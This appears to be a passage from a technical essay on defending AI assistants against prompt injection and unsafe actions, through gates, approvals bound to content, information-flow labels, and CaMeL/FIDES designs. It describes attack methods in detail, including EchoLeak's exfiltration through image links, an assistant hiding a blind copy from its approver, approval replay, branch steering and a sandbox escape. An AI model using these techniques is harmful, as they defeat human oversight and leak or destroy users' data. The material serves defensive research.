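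Writing a specification of every program for the gate recreates much of the information that a structured action would have contained from the start. This effort may be worthwhile for a coding assistant, since programmers need hundreds of commands, but the invoice job needs only about four operations.

### Why a rule that allows Python allows almost anything

Per-program specifications don't work for an interpreter, a program that runs whatever code it receives. Python can delete files, open network connections and start other programs. A rule that allows any command beginning with `python` therefore allows all of these, even if another rule forbids `rm`, because Python can delete files by making the `unlink` system call itself.

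The gate could read the code before allowing it, but no checker can determine what every program will do. Short scripts are often easy to understand, but the code may load other files or act on data the gate hasn't read, and a file containing the code may change before Python opens it.

Anthropic reported that in June 2026, 43% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had rules allowing interpreters such as Python or Node, and another 5% allowed any shell command. It called the interpreter rules essentially equivalent to allowing everything. Only 49.5% of these users had written any allow rule for shell commands by hand. If all three figures are shares of the same users, nearly everyone who wrote such a rule had allowed almost any shell command. Auto mode ignores these broad rules so that its classifier still checks the commands, but the rules apply again when the user switches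 to another mode.

Many programs that don't look like interpreters can act as one. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code warns that some development tools execute their arguments as a command, so a rule that allows such a tool with any arguments allows any command. It calls rules that try to restrict a command's arguments "fragile", because the same request can be written in several ways. It also says that a rule that blocks a command or requires approval for it "isn't a security boundary around the program", and recommends using a sandbox when a restriction has to hold.

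A command can do more than its text shows, even when it runs exactly as approved. In *Approval Laundering*, Wang (2026) approved a specific `git commit` command, which saves changes to a code project. The project contained a hook, a script that Git runs automatically before each commit, and this one added every changed file. Claude Code ran the command exactly as approved, but in 9 of 20 runs the commit included a file that the approval didn't cover. Wang had set up the hook, but nobody had attacked the assistant. Tying approvals to the tool, arguments, session and expiry time made no significant difference, because all of those were already correct.

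Structured actions limit an assistant to operations somebody has programmed in advance, which is why coding assistants keep a shell. A designer can combine the two interfaces. The assistant can run scripts in a sandbox that has no access to the user's original files or the network, and use structured actions for the few operations that delete files or send data out.

### A gate for "delete"

For one surplus invoice, the model would fill in a record with the operation, the label of the folder, the name of the file to remove and the name of the copy to keep. The gate could handle it like this:

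```
gate_delete(action, grant):
    # Validate the type
    refuse unless action has exactly: operation, folder, name, keep
    refuse unless operation is "move_to_trash"
    refuse unless name and keep are two different plain file names

    # Resolve the path to one real object
    dir  = folder_handles[action.folder]
    file = open(dir, action.name, follow_links = no)
    copy = open(dir, action.keep, follow_links = no)
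    refuse unless both are regular files with identical bytes
    id   = (disk, file number, hash of the file's bytes)

    # Check scope
    refuse unless grant allows this operation in dir, now, with moves left

    # Bind any approval to this object and its content
    if grant requires approval:
        use_once(approval, must_match = hash(action, id))

    # Execute through the same handle, then verify
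    moved = rename(dir, action.name, trash, new_unique_name)
    if identity(moved) differs from id:
        put it back, record the mismatch and refuse

    # Record
    record(action, id, grant, approval, result)
```

The gate rejects records with extra fields because the code that executes the action might act on a field the gate has no rule for. A plain file name contains no slash and isn't `..`, so it can't lead out of the folder.

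Opening the files instead of comparing their paths is necessary because links can make two paths lead to the same file. A symbolic link is a small file that contains another path, which the kernel normally follows. If `invoice-0412.pdf` were a symbolic link to `invoice-0412 (1).pdf`, a comparison that followed links would read the same file twice, report two identical copies and let the assistant remove the only copy. A hard link is a second name for the same file. Removing one name leaves the file intact, but overwriting the file through one name also changes what appears under the other, which could be in the Invoices folder. Li's ShellPlan therefore refuses to overwrite an existing file that has more than one name.

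The order of the steps matters because files can change while the gate is working. If the gate checks a path and another program then swaps a folder in that path for a link, the deletion follows the link, because the kernel looks up the path again from the beginning. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use error. An open folder handle prevents this error because it keeps referring to the same folder whatever happens to the folder's name.

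On Unix-like systems, a program can open a file and examine it through the handle, but `unlink` and `rename` take a name, so another program could put a different file under that name just before the move. The pseudocode therefore moves the file first and then checks that the right one arrived. Because `file` stays open, the file system can't reuse its inode number for a new file. The trash has to be on the same disk, since a move to another disk is a copy followed by a deletion. Deleting the right file is easier on Windows, where a program can mark an open file for deletion through its handle.

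The gate also has to process deletions one at a time. Otherwise, if two requests each name the other's file as the copy to keep, both could pass the comparison before either file is moved, and both copies would end up in the trash.

A program that the assistant has been tricked into running could swap files at the right moment, and a folder that synchronises with another computer can do so by accident, but a stranger who can only send email can't. Li tested ShellPlan against a program that kept switching a folder between a real folder and a link to a location outside the permitted area. In 1,000 attempts, ShellPlan never wrote outside that area, but 741 attempts ended in errors that its code didn't handle. Stopping with an error is the right way to fail, though these errors would confuse a user.

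Language models make the gap between checking a file and acting on it much longer. A model may compare two invoices, write several more tool calls and request the deletion a minute later. *Mind the Gap* (2025) studied errors caused by this gap and proposed, among other measures, combining the check and the action in a single tool, as `gate_delete` does with the comparison and the move. According to a July 2026 survey, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, its measures together reduced the share of runs with such an error from 12% to 8% on a benchmark of 66 tasks, a fairly small improvement. The survey also cites work that found the same race in ten open-source browser agents, where a web page can change between the agent's plan and its click.

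### Approvals bound to content and used once

Some actions need approval from a person or from a classifier standing in for one. The gate must ensure that the action that runs is the one that was approved. `gate_delete` uses a hash, a short value computed from data, which in practice changes if any byte of the data changes. The approval stores a hash of the record, the file's identity and the file's contents, so it is not valid for any other file, or for the same file after an edit.

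In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) examined whether common software for building AI agents ensures that the action that runs is the one that was approved. They could measure this for eight approval mechanisms. In four, the action could still be changed after approval, for example by the code that resumed the paused run, a later hook or a stored message history. Three resisted every change they tried, and one resisted changes through its normal interface but not by somebody who could write to its database.

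Their own gateway first puts each action into a standard form. It makes paths absolute, resolves links and converts email addresses to a single spelling, so that trivial differences in wording don't produce different hashes. It then stores the action, asks for approval and executes the stored version. If the assistant submits different arguments with the approval, the gateway refuses the request. In their scripted tests, when approvals weren't tied to a specific action, an attacker could always substitute arguments or swap a link after approval. Tying each approval to its action stopped every attempt. The design almost guarantees this result, but the tests are a useful check on the code.

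Each approval must also work only once. Otherwise an assistant with permission to send Dana one summary could send it fifty times. Five of the mechanisms Kodathala and colleagues audited recorded that an approval had been used only in the state of the current run, so restoring an earlier state made the approval work again. The gate should therefore keep its own list of used approvals in storage the assistant can't alter, and add each approval to the list before the action starts.

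*Agenra* (2026), a language for writing authorisation rules, explicitly limits each permit to one exact call, and a failed call still uses up the permit. A system could instead restore the permit after an error, but an error doesn't prove that the action had no effect.

### A gate for "send"

Email raises that problem in its clearest form, and it has no file handle to rely on. The gate can resolve the recipients and attachments itself:

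```
gate_send(action, grant):
    refuse unless action has exactly: operation, to, subject, body, attachments
    refuse unless operation is "send"
    recipients = [contacts[label] for label in action.to]
    files      = [read_once(folder_handles[a.folder], a.name, follow_links = no)
                  for a in action.attachments]
    message    = build(recipients, action.subject, action.body, files)

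    refuse unless grant allows sending to every recipient, now, with messages left
    refuse unless grant allows every file to go to these recipients
    if grant requires approval:
        use_once(approval, must_match = hash(recipients, message))

    record("attempting", recipients, hash(message))
    result = submit(recipients, message)
    record(result)
```

The model supplies a label such as "Dana", and the gate looks up the full address in a contact list that incoming mail can't change. The record has no field for blind copies, so the gate refuses any request that adds one. Attachments need the same care as files for deletion. If the approval covered only an attachment's path, somebody could replace the file between approval and sending. The gate therefore reads each file once, builds the complete message from those bytes and sends exactly that message.

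Kodathala and colleagues show why the recipients shown to an approver must come from the action itself. In their example, a user asks an assistant to email a report to a manager, and the assistant adds a blind copy to an outsider but leaves it out of its description. All 15 language models tested as approvers approved the email when they saw only the assistant's description, but refused it when they saw a summary that the gateway had produced from the actual call.

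An approval request can also be too vague to tie the approval to a specific action. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, provides a form for asking users questions. In a test of that form, payments of 10 and 10,000 to two different accounts produced identical requests, and both payments went through after the user's side accepted.

The gate controls which address the summary is sent to, but not where it goes after that. If Dana's address is a mailing list, the provider's server will send the summary to everyone on it, and Dana may have a rule that forwards mail elsewhere. A designer could make the gate refuse known list addresses, but it can't detect every list or forwarding rule.

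If the connection fails just after `submit`, the server may or may not have accepted the message. If the gate retries, Dana may receive two copies, and if it doesn't, she may receive none. Single-use approval doesn't resolve this. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026) shows that limiting an action to one approved attempt, with retries, guarantees a single outside effect only if the receiving service recognises and ignores repeated requests. Each retry therefore has to carry the same identifier. Many payment services support such identifiers, but ordinary mail servers don't promise to. The gate can retry a summary of invoices, because a second copy is harmless. For a message that tells somebody to make a payment, it would be safer to stop and report that the result is unknown.

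### Jing's experiment

In a September 2026 experiment, Jing measured how much such a gate achieves (*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, 2026). Jing's gate had 1,635 lines of Python and 17 rules, and it could allow an action, refuse it or ask for confirmation. Jing assumed that the assistant itself was the adversary, either because of an injection or for some other reason.

The benchmark had 313 cases. Of these, 54 were normal tasks, 74 were openly dangerous operations and 122 were dangerous operations in disguise. Another 31 changed an action after approval or misused an approval, and 32 broke something the gate needed, such as its policy file, to test whether it would then refuse. Jing ran them against eight variants, from no gate to the full gate with an operating-system sandbox. The main measure was how many disguised operations got through, excluding five that could never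 have run.

| Variant | Disguised dangerous operations that got through | Normal tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| Direct execution | 98.3% (115 of 117) | 0% |
| String rules | 43.6% (51 of 117) | 0% |
| Structured actions only | 22.2% (4 of 18) | 0% |
| Full gate | 30.8% (36 of 117) | 0% |
| Full gate with a sandbox | 7.7% (9 of 117) | 11.1% (6 of 54) |

String rules stopped 64 operations that direct execution allowed. The rest of the gate stopped only 15 more, and the sandbox stopped another 27. Many of those 27 used an alternative form of a path or reached files through another interpreter, which fits the problems Li found with shell strings. Jing's full gate accepted shell commands as well as structured actions, so an attacker could use the weaker shell interface.

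The experiment therefore provides little evidence about structured actions. The variant that accepted only structured actions was tested on just 18 attacks, because the other disguised operations existed only as shell commands. With so few attacks, the 95% confidence interval for its rate runs from 9% to 45%, which includes the rates for both string rules and the full gate. The main argument for structured actions is still what a gate can establish from them.

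In Jing's first version, an approval covered the record that described an action but not the script the action would run, so an assistant could get approval, replace the script and run the new one. In an end-to-end test of seven such swaps, two deleted a decoy file. Jing then made both the gate and the program that executes actions recompute the script's hash before it runs, and all seven swaps failed. On the 31 cases of changed actions and misused approvals, adding this check at execution raised the share blocked from 61.3% to 90.3%.

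A later version accepted the same approval more than once. It blocked 77.8% of replay attempts, and making approvals single-use raised this to 100%. The defect was hard to notice because each replay looked like an ordinary approved action in the results. Another defect made the gate refuse some structured actions for no reason, and a further one made it lose log entries when several processes wrote at once. Jing found all four defects by running tests rather than reviewing the design, which is a strong argument for testing a gate with real files that it can delete.

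The figure of 7.7% comes from Jing's model of how the sandbox would behave, not from running every case. Jing also ran 94 of the disguised commands against the real sandbox. Of the 66 that gave a usable result, five (7.6%) had an effect. The close match between the two rates is probably a coincidence, because none of the five cases the model had predicted were among the five that occurred. Comparing the same commands with the sandbox on and off gives better evidence. In 45 of 88 pairs, the sandbox stopped a command that otherwise ran, and no command ran only with the sandbox on.

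Three of the five commands that took effect deleted files inside the permitted workspace, and a fourth was hard to interpret because of scratch files the assistant had made for itself. The fifth escaped the sandbox and deleted a decoy file on another disk volume, and the system reported success. The sandbox blocked writing anywhere outside the workspace, but it blocked deletion only on the volume that held the workspace. This contradicts an assumption in Jing's model that a sandbox that blocks writing to a file also blocks deleting it. The gap is serious for an assistant that cleans up files, because many people keep their backups on a second disk.

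Jing had the same kind of accident with the sandbox switched off. Two test commands reached the live system through a network path and deleted a protected file. A check between cases detected the loss, and Jing restored the file and excluded such commands from the next run.

All the false refusals in the table came from the sandbox. Jing's model had originally refused 11 of the 54 normal tasks, but the real sandbox would have allowed five of them, which only read files. The other six failed because the gate and the sandbox had different boundaries. For example, the gate allowed writing in the workspace and a temporary folder, while the sandbox allowed it only in the session's working folder. Giving both the same list of folders would probably remove some of these refusals without weakening security.

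Jing also tested whether instructions could replace the gate. Jing prompted three models to seek approval before anything dangerous, then had them judge 150 of the cases five times each. By majority vote, Claude Opus 5 let through 53 of 59 disguised operations, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 56 and GPT-6 Astra all 59. These counts overstate the failures, because Jing treated a request for confirmation as if the action had run. GPT-6 Astra asked for confirmation in 32.7% of all its calls, and a person might have said no. Jing did this because an assistant working alone may approve its own requests. Jing scored the gate the same way, which may exaggerate its failures too, including the 23% of openly dangerous operations that the version with the sandbox let through.

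Jing worked alone, wrote both the gate and the attacks, and ran everything on one Windows 11 machine. The paper has not been peer reviewed. The order of the variants is believable because each added layer stopped operations and let no new ones through, but the percentages depend on which disguises Jing thought of. The paths, the shell and the sandbox would be different on a Mac or Linux computer.

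## Keeping untrusted text from steering actions

The deletion gate can determine which file the assistant proposes to move, but not whether the user's sentence or the stranger's email led the model to propose it. Information-flow control tracks this. The harness labels each piece of data, derives labels for anything computed from it, and checks the labels before data reaches a sink, such as an operation that deletes a file or sends a message. The method dates from the 1970s, and researchers have recently adapted it to language-model assistants.

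### Who influenced a value and who may see it

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use labels with two parts. The integrity part can list everyone who may have influenced a value, and the confidentiality part everyone who may read it. When the harness computes a value z from x and y, the two lists combine in opposite ways:

- writers(z) = writers(x) ∪ writers(y)
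- readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

When the assistant combines two inputs, anyone who influenced either one may have influenced the result, and only people allowed to read both are allowed to read the result. For example, suppose a supplier wrote an invoice that the user and Dana are both allowed to read, and only the user is allowed to read a tax return. If the assistant summarizes the two documents together, the supplier may have influenced the summary, and only the user is allowed to read it.

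Rules based on these labels determine which tool calls are allowed. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) call the two basic rules "trusted action" and "permitted flow". Trusted action allows a consequential tool call only if no untrusted party influenced the decision to make it or the arguments that matter. Permitted flow allows a call that sends data only if every recipient is allowed to read that data.

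If the stranger's email makes the assistant clear the Invoices folder, the assistant breaks only the trusted-action rule, because no data leaves the computer. If the assistant attaches the tax return to Dana's email by mistake, it breaks only the permitted-flow rule. Copying the summary to the stranger's address breaks both. Enforcing only the permitted-flow rule doesn't prevent prompt injection, as Costa and colleagues point out, but it limits what an injection can leak.

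If the user were the only listed reader of the invoices, permitted flow, applied strictly, would also block the summary the user asked for. Kolluri and colleagues therefore let a sending tool run if the call satisfies either rule. Sending Dana the summary is a trusted action because the user asked for it, and by asking, the user decided to share the contents.

The labels are hard to use with a language model because nobody can reliably tell which parts of its context affected its output. The harness therefore has to give the output the combined label of everything the model has read. After the model reads one email from a stranger, the stranger counts as a possible writer of every later tool call, and the trusted-action rule blocks all deletions, including the 37 that the user wants.

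### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

One well-known rule of thumb is based only on what an assistant can do. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker can easily get an assistant with all three to fetch private data and send it out. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had demonstrated such an attack, and says the vendors usually fixed the problem by closing the channel through which the data left.

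An attacker can get an assistant to delete files even if it has no way to send data out. Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An assistant that reads mail and manages files but can't send anything lacks the third part, yet a malicious email could still get it to delete a folder of invoices. Willison's rule doesn't cover this case because it addresses data theft. In his own example, an email asks the assistant to forward password-reset messages and then delete them, but the deletion only hides the theft.

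Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta and covers more. It lists three properties:

- A: the assistant can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

An assistant should have at most two of these three properties in one session: it processes untrusted input, it can access private data or sensitive systems, and it can change state or communicate externally. If a task needs all three, the assistant needs supervision, such as human approval. An assistant that reads mail and can delete files but not send email still has all three, because mail contains both untrusted text and private data, and deleting a file changes state. It therefore may not run unsupervised.

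This result depends on what B covers. Suppose an assistant reads strangers' mail, which gives it A, and tidies a folder of holiday photographs already published online, which gives it C. If B covers only secrets, the rule allows the assistant to run unsupervised, and the user may lose the photographs. But Meta describes a successful injection against an assistant without B as having "no meaningful impact", which suggests that B includes anything whose loss would matter. On that reading, an assistant that can delete something valuable already has B and C, so it must not read untrusted content without supervision.

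Meta also counts an assistant as lacking C if it can send mail only to trusted recipients. The equivalent for deletion would be a tool that can move only byte-identical copies to the trash.

### EchoLeak

In 2025, researchers at Aim Security showed that a stranger could have used Copilot, Microsoft's assistant for its office software, to extract a company's internal files, even though Copilot could not send email on its own. They called the attack EchoLeak. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs it.

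The attacker sent an employee an email worded like an ordinary request to a person. It asked the reader to compile confidential project files and, for compliance reasons, not to mention the email. This wording got past Microsoft's injection classifier. When the employee later asked Copilot about an internal matter, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents and followed the email's instructions. It added an image to its answer, with the confidential text in the image's web address. The chat window loaded images automatically, so it sent out the text when it requested that address, even though the employee hadn't clicked anything.

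Two more defences should have prevented this. A filter removed external links from Copilot's answers, but it missed links written in a notation that puts the address on a separate line. The chat window also loaded images only from approved domains, but one approved domain hosted a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any address given to it, so the attacker routed the request through Teams.

Aim Security reported EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) in January 2025, Microsoft fixed it on its servers in May, and the details became public in June. The flaw has a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, according to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used it against a customer. Reddy and Gujral write that such attacks were "largely considered theoretical" before EchoLeak, but Willison (2025) described it as a variant of attacks already seen in a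 dozen products.

In terms of labels, Copilot's answer had the stranger among its writers and only the employee among its readers. Loading the image sent part of that answer to whoever ran the server, which violates permitted flow. The harness could have caught this only if its designer had treated displaying an answer as a sink and had worked out that the Teams service could pass data to anyone on the internet. Costa and colleagues treat replies to the user as harmless by default and check only tool calls. They add that a designer can check replies too, and a chat window that loads images needs that check.

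### The case for never offering the combination

Willison concludes that people who combine tools themselves can stay safe only by avoiding the trifecta. Vendors can't protect them, because no single vendor controls which tools they combine.

However, combining untrusted content, private data and outgoing messages is often what makes an assistant useful. Meta's example is an email assistant that summarises new messages from anybody, uses the existing inbox for background and sends replies. Meta acknowledges that its rule is a poor fit for some of the most wanted uses, such as background tasks where nobody is present to approve anything. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives an even clearer example, in which a user asks an assistant to answer an email with the information its sender wants, taken from other recent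 emails. The assistant can't do this without all three.

A vendor could refuse the full combination and still offer the invoice job, because ordinary code can find identical files without a model reading them and the summary goes to only one recipient.

Willison's argument is strong against a single model that reads everything and can call every tool, but weaker against a system that divides those abilities between separate parts. Willison himself has proposed and praised such systems.

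### Two models, one of them without tools

In 2023, Willison proposed the Dual LLM pattern. A privileged model, the planner, receives the user's request and can call tools. A quarantined model, the reader, processes untrusted text and has no tools. The harness stores the reader's answer under a name such as `$email-summary-1`. The planner can write an instruction to show `$email-summary-1` to the user, but it never receives the stored text.

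Two years later, Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind found a flaw in this design. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains the flaw with their example. A user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested in the last meeting, and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The planner correctly plans to find the address and send the document. But the reader takes the address from the notes, so an attacker who can write in them can make the reader return a different address. The assistant then performs exactly the planned steps and sends the document to the attacker.

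*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes control-flow integrity from data-flow security. Control-flow integrity means that untrusted text can't change which actions run, in which order or under which conditions. Data-flow security means that untrusted text can't manipulate the values those actions use. Splitting the model in two provides control-flow integrity but not data-flow security.

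### CaMeL, step by step

Debenedetti and colleagues' system, CaMeL, adds labels to the two-model design. It works as follows:

1. The planner sees the user's request and writes a complete program in a restricted version of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and makes the tool calls itself.
3. Where the program needs to interpret untrusted text, it calls the reader, which must return a value of a stated type, such as an email address.
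4. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and permitted readers, and carries these labels over to anything it computes from the value.
5. Before each tool call, a policy function examines the tool, the arguments and their labels, and allows or denies the call.

CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", uses "capabilities" to mean its labels on data. These differ from the capabilities Hardy wanted for Tymshare's compiler, which were unforgeable references.

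For the invoice job, the planner might write this program:

```
lines = []
for pair in identical_pairs("Downloads"):
    if ask_reader("Is this an invoice?", pair.surplus, bool):
        move_to_trash(pair.surplus, keep = pair.keep)
        line = ask_reader("Supplier, date, total", pair.keep, InvoiceLine)
        lines.append(line)

mail    = search_mail("Dana")
address = ask_reader("What is Dana's address?", mail, EmailAddress)
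send_email(to = address, subject = "Duplicate invoices", body = lines)
```

The stranger's email arrives in the results of `search_mail`. The planner has already finished the program by then and never reads those results, so the email can't add a step that clears the Invoices folder. The interpreter passes the email to the reader, which may well be misled by it. But the reader has no tools, and the interpreter accepts only one email address from it here. At most, the stranger can get the reader to return the outside address instead of Dana's.

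The label on `address` prevents that too. The interpreter computed the value from the whole search result, so the stranger is among its sources. The policy for `send_email` requires a trusted recipient, so the interpreter stops and asks the user about the address. It would ask even if the reader had found Dana's real address, because the label records who could have influenced the answer, not whether anybody did. If the program had taken the address from a protected contact list, as `gate_send` does, the stranger could not have influenced it and the interpreter would not have asked.

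The call to `move_to_trash` is harder to judge. Whether a file goes to the trash depends on the reader's answer about that file, so whoever wrote the file has influenced a deletion. A strict trusted-action rule would block the call. Costa and colleagues solve this by recording the type of an answer in its label. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit and cannot contain an instruction, so a policy can allow such answers where it would block free text.

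The harm a one-bit answer can do still depends on the question. In this program, a wrong "yes" puts a duplicate in the trash while an identical file stays in Downloads. A wrong "yes" to "should this folder be cleared?" would do much more harm, even though it is also one bit.

CaMeL also improves privacy. The planner needs a capable model, which a vendor will probably host, but the reader can be a smaller model on the user's computer. Then the planner's vendor never receives the mail.

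### FIDES and the cost of strict rules

According to Willison, CaMeL's designers wrote that the system "effectively solves" the AgentDojo benchmark and that prompt injection is "not fully solved". According to Kolluri and colleagues, CaMeL and a similar system, FIDES, reduce task completion on that benchmark by up to 30%.

FIDES, a system by Costa and colleagues, uses a planner that chooses one action at a time instead of writing a whole program in advance. When a tool returns data whose label would restrict later actions, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner may open the variable, but everything it does afterwards carries the data's label.

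Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with the model GPT-4o. With no attack under way, the assistants completed these percentages of tasks:

| Assistant | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no label rules | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary, with label rules | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, with label rules | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

In the middle row, one model reads everything and the harness still enforces the labels. Hiding data recovers part of the loss, except in the travel tasks. The ordinary assistant lost nothing there because many travel tools are allowed to run after the model has read untrusted text. GPT-4o also used FIDES's variables poorly in those tasks. With o1, a reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of them.

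Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful attacks against the ordinary assistant without rules and none against either assistant with rules. FIDES without rules let 21 through, because nothing stopped the planner from opening a variable and following instructions inside it. The guarantee therefore comes from the rules, and hiding data mainly helps the assistant complete tasks under them.

AgentDojo's automatic scoring recorded three successful attacks against FIDES with rules, and the count fell to zero only after Costa and colleagues inspected and reclassified all three. One reason they gave for reclassifying an attack was that it had altered text without changing the assistant's actions or breaching confidentiality. A false total in Dana's summary would fit that description. To get a clear baseline, they also marked as untrusted exactly the data fields that AgentDojo's attacks use. The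 designer of a real assistant has to guess which fields strangers can write to.

But using fixed attacks is less of a weakness here than in tests of models and filters, because if the labels are right, the rules give the same decision however the attacker words the email.

### Later work on the same design

CaMeL checks each tool call only when the program reaches it. In the invoice program, 37 files would already be in the trash when the interpreter objected to the address. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, check the whole program before it runs. Their software turns it into a diagram of possible states and tests that against rules in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must hold at every point or must eventually happen. One of their rules, adapted to email, would be:

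AG(call_send_email ⇒ recipient_trusted)

AG means "at every point on every possible run". The invoice program would fail this test before touching a file. The checker would return the run that breaks the rule, and the planner could rewrite the program to use the contact list. CaMeLoT can also require that something happens, for example that every incident ticket the assistant opens gets closed. It simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe programs. It leaves rules about exact values and readers to CaMeL's run-time checks.

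Splitting work between several assistants can undo CaMeL's protection. In a case from *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), an attacker plants an instruction in a database. One assistant reads the database and reports to a coordinator, and CaMeL treats the text as untrusted at both steps. But when the instruction reaches a third assistant, which handles email, that assistant's planner reads the instruction directly, and the assistant sends private information to the attacker. To prevent this, the message would have to stay labeled as untrusted when it passes from one assistant to another.

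The formal guarantees are also narrower than they may sound. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) argues that neither CaMeL nor FIDES gives a sound guarantee for arbitrary programs that generate code. Costa and colleagues prove a property that covers data an assistant sends directly, but not what an observer can infer from its choice of actions. If an assistant emails a supplier only when a private file mentions a lawsuit, sending the email reveals something about the file even if the email's text is harmless. Costa and colleagues considered preventing such leaks too, but doing so would forbid nearly every publicly visible action after the assistant reads a secret.

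### Six patterns and what each forbids

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose assistants can give reliable guarantees with current language models. They recommend building more limited assistants, in which untrusted input cannot trigger any consequential action once the assistant has read it. They describe six design patterns, including the two-model design and CaMeL's use of a program.

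| Pattern | What it forbids | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | Feeding the result of an action back to the model | Nothing to the choice of actions, if the text is in the data |
| Plan-then-execute | Letting tool results change the planned list of actions | Change the values the actions use, such as a recipient or a total |
| Map-reduce | Reading several untrusted documents together, or giving the model that reads them tools | Misrepresent the document that contains it |
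| Dual LLM | Showing untrusted text to the model that calls tools | Corrupt a stored value that this model passes on |
| Code-then-execute | Departing from a program written before any untrusted text arrives | Corrupt values, including those that decide between branches |
| Context-minimization | Keeping the user's prompt in the context after it has served its purpose | Act through tool results, which remain in the context |

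Context-minimization is meant to block hostile text in the user's own prompt, such as a customer's attempt to talk a sales chatbot into a large discount. The chatbot turns the request into a database query, removes the request from its context, and writes its answer from the query's results.

In one of their map-reduce examples, which is close to the invoice job, an assistant has to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. A separate model reads each file and returns only whether it is an invoice. A hostile file can cause the model to count it as an invoice, but it can't affect how the assistant treats any other file. The invoice program above follows the same pattern when it queries the reader about one file at a time.

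A fixed plan can protect less than expected if its steps are too general. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider a file assistant that commits in advance to using only `find` and `mv`, the Unix commands for searching and moving. Hostile text could still get it to find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive. For such an assistant, they recommend using one isolated model per file.

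### When the email contains the task

All these designs assume that the user's request determines the actions, but some requests don't. Costa and colleagues classed a task as data-dependent if the right actions depend on what the assistant finds. In AgentDojo, that was 5% of the workspace tasks, but about 43% of the Slack tasks and 44% of the banking tasks. Many of the banking tasks tell the assistant to read a file and follow its instructions. Reading the file lowers the integrity of everything afterwards, so FIDES correctly refuses to make the payment the file asks for, and the user doesn't get the task done.

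FIDES can handle some of these tasks by limiting the information that reaches the planner. If a user wants a meeting scheduled whenever an email requests one, the reader first outputs yes or no for whether the email does so, and only that output reaches the planner. A second call extracts the date and participants into a variable. The reader can also choose from a short list of actions, such as scheduling a meeting, sending an out-of-office reply or forwarding a message. This works badly for the request in the Comet demonstration, which was to complete the organisation tasks in the inbox, because if the list includes deleting files, whoever writes the email can get the reader to choose that option.

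Kolluri and colleagues offer another solution in Prudentia, an assistant built on FIDES. Prudentia can ask the user to endorse an email, meaning to vouch for its contents. It then treats the text as trusted, so the user answers one question for an email with ten chores instead of ten. But a user who endorses a malicious email approves all ten chores at once, including any deletions. The email in the Comet demonstration looked like a friendly colleague's list, so a user might well have endorsed it. Asking about each chore separately would at least have shown the user which files the assistant was going to delete.

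### False content that gives no orders

Suppose a supplier's invoice contains the wrong total but no instructions. The assistant sends the message the user requested to the right person. The message passes every rule, but Dana gets a false figure. Costa and colleagues mention a similar case, in which an email causes the reader to return an empty summary. They note that a stricter policy could also require the message body to be trusted. Under that policy, though, the assistant could never send a summary of anything an outsider wrote.

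A deceived reader can also hide data in its answer. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a reader that drafts a reply to an attacker's email and encodes private information in the reply using invisible characters. The harness can limit this by giving the reader only the document it needs. In the invoice program, the reader receives one invoice at a time, so it can't leak any others.

### Assistants that work from screenshots

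An assistant that operates a computer by clicking normally looks at the screen before each step. A planner barred from seeing untrusted content can't do this, since the screen may show an advertisement or a stranger's message. Foerster and colleagues had the planner write a complete program in advance, with branches for whatever the screen might show, such as a cookie notice or a failed click. The program queries a separate vision model that looks at the screen.

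Their programs were much larger than CaMeL's usual ones, averaging 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for AgentDojo. On OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary desktop tasks, the design kept up to 57% of frontier models' performance.

If the assistant's program is fixed before it reads untrusted text, that text can't add actions, but it can still lead the assistant to take the wrong branch. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. They disguised an advertisement as a cookie notice, and because the program already contained a step for dismissing such notices, the assistant clicked on the advertisement and landed on the attacker's website. A label rule can't be used to determine what a click will do, so they tried cross-checks instead, either comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying structure or asking a second model. They also devised an attack on each cross-check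 to expose its weakness.

Another reason to prefer structured actions for deletion is that an assistant clicking through a file manager might mistake a fake dialog box for a real one.

### Tired users and policy questions

Someone has to decide which sources to trust and who may read each document, and keep those decisions up to date. The CaMeL paper lists this as a limitation, along with user fatigue from too many questions. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says he is "deeply nervous" about anything that makes end users think about security policies.

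Kolluri and colleagues respond that assistants without labels usually request approval more often. Many current assistants request it for every consequential action, whereas one with labels needs it only when an action fails a rule. They counted the approvals each assistant would have needed for the AgentDojo tasks it completed. With o3-mini, an ordinary assistant needed about 48, the same assistant with label rules 32, and FIDES 19. The share of tasks completed without any approval was 24% for the ordinary assistant, 50% for FIDES, and 59% for Prudentia.

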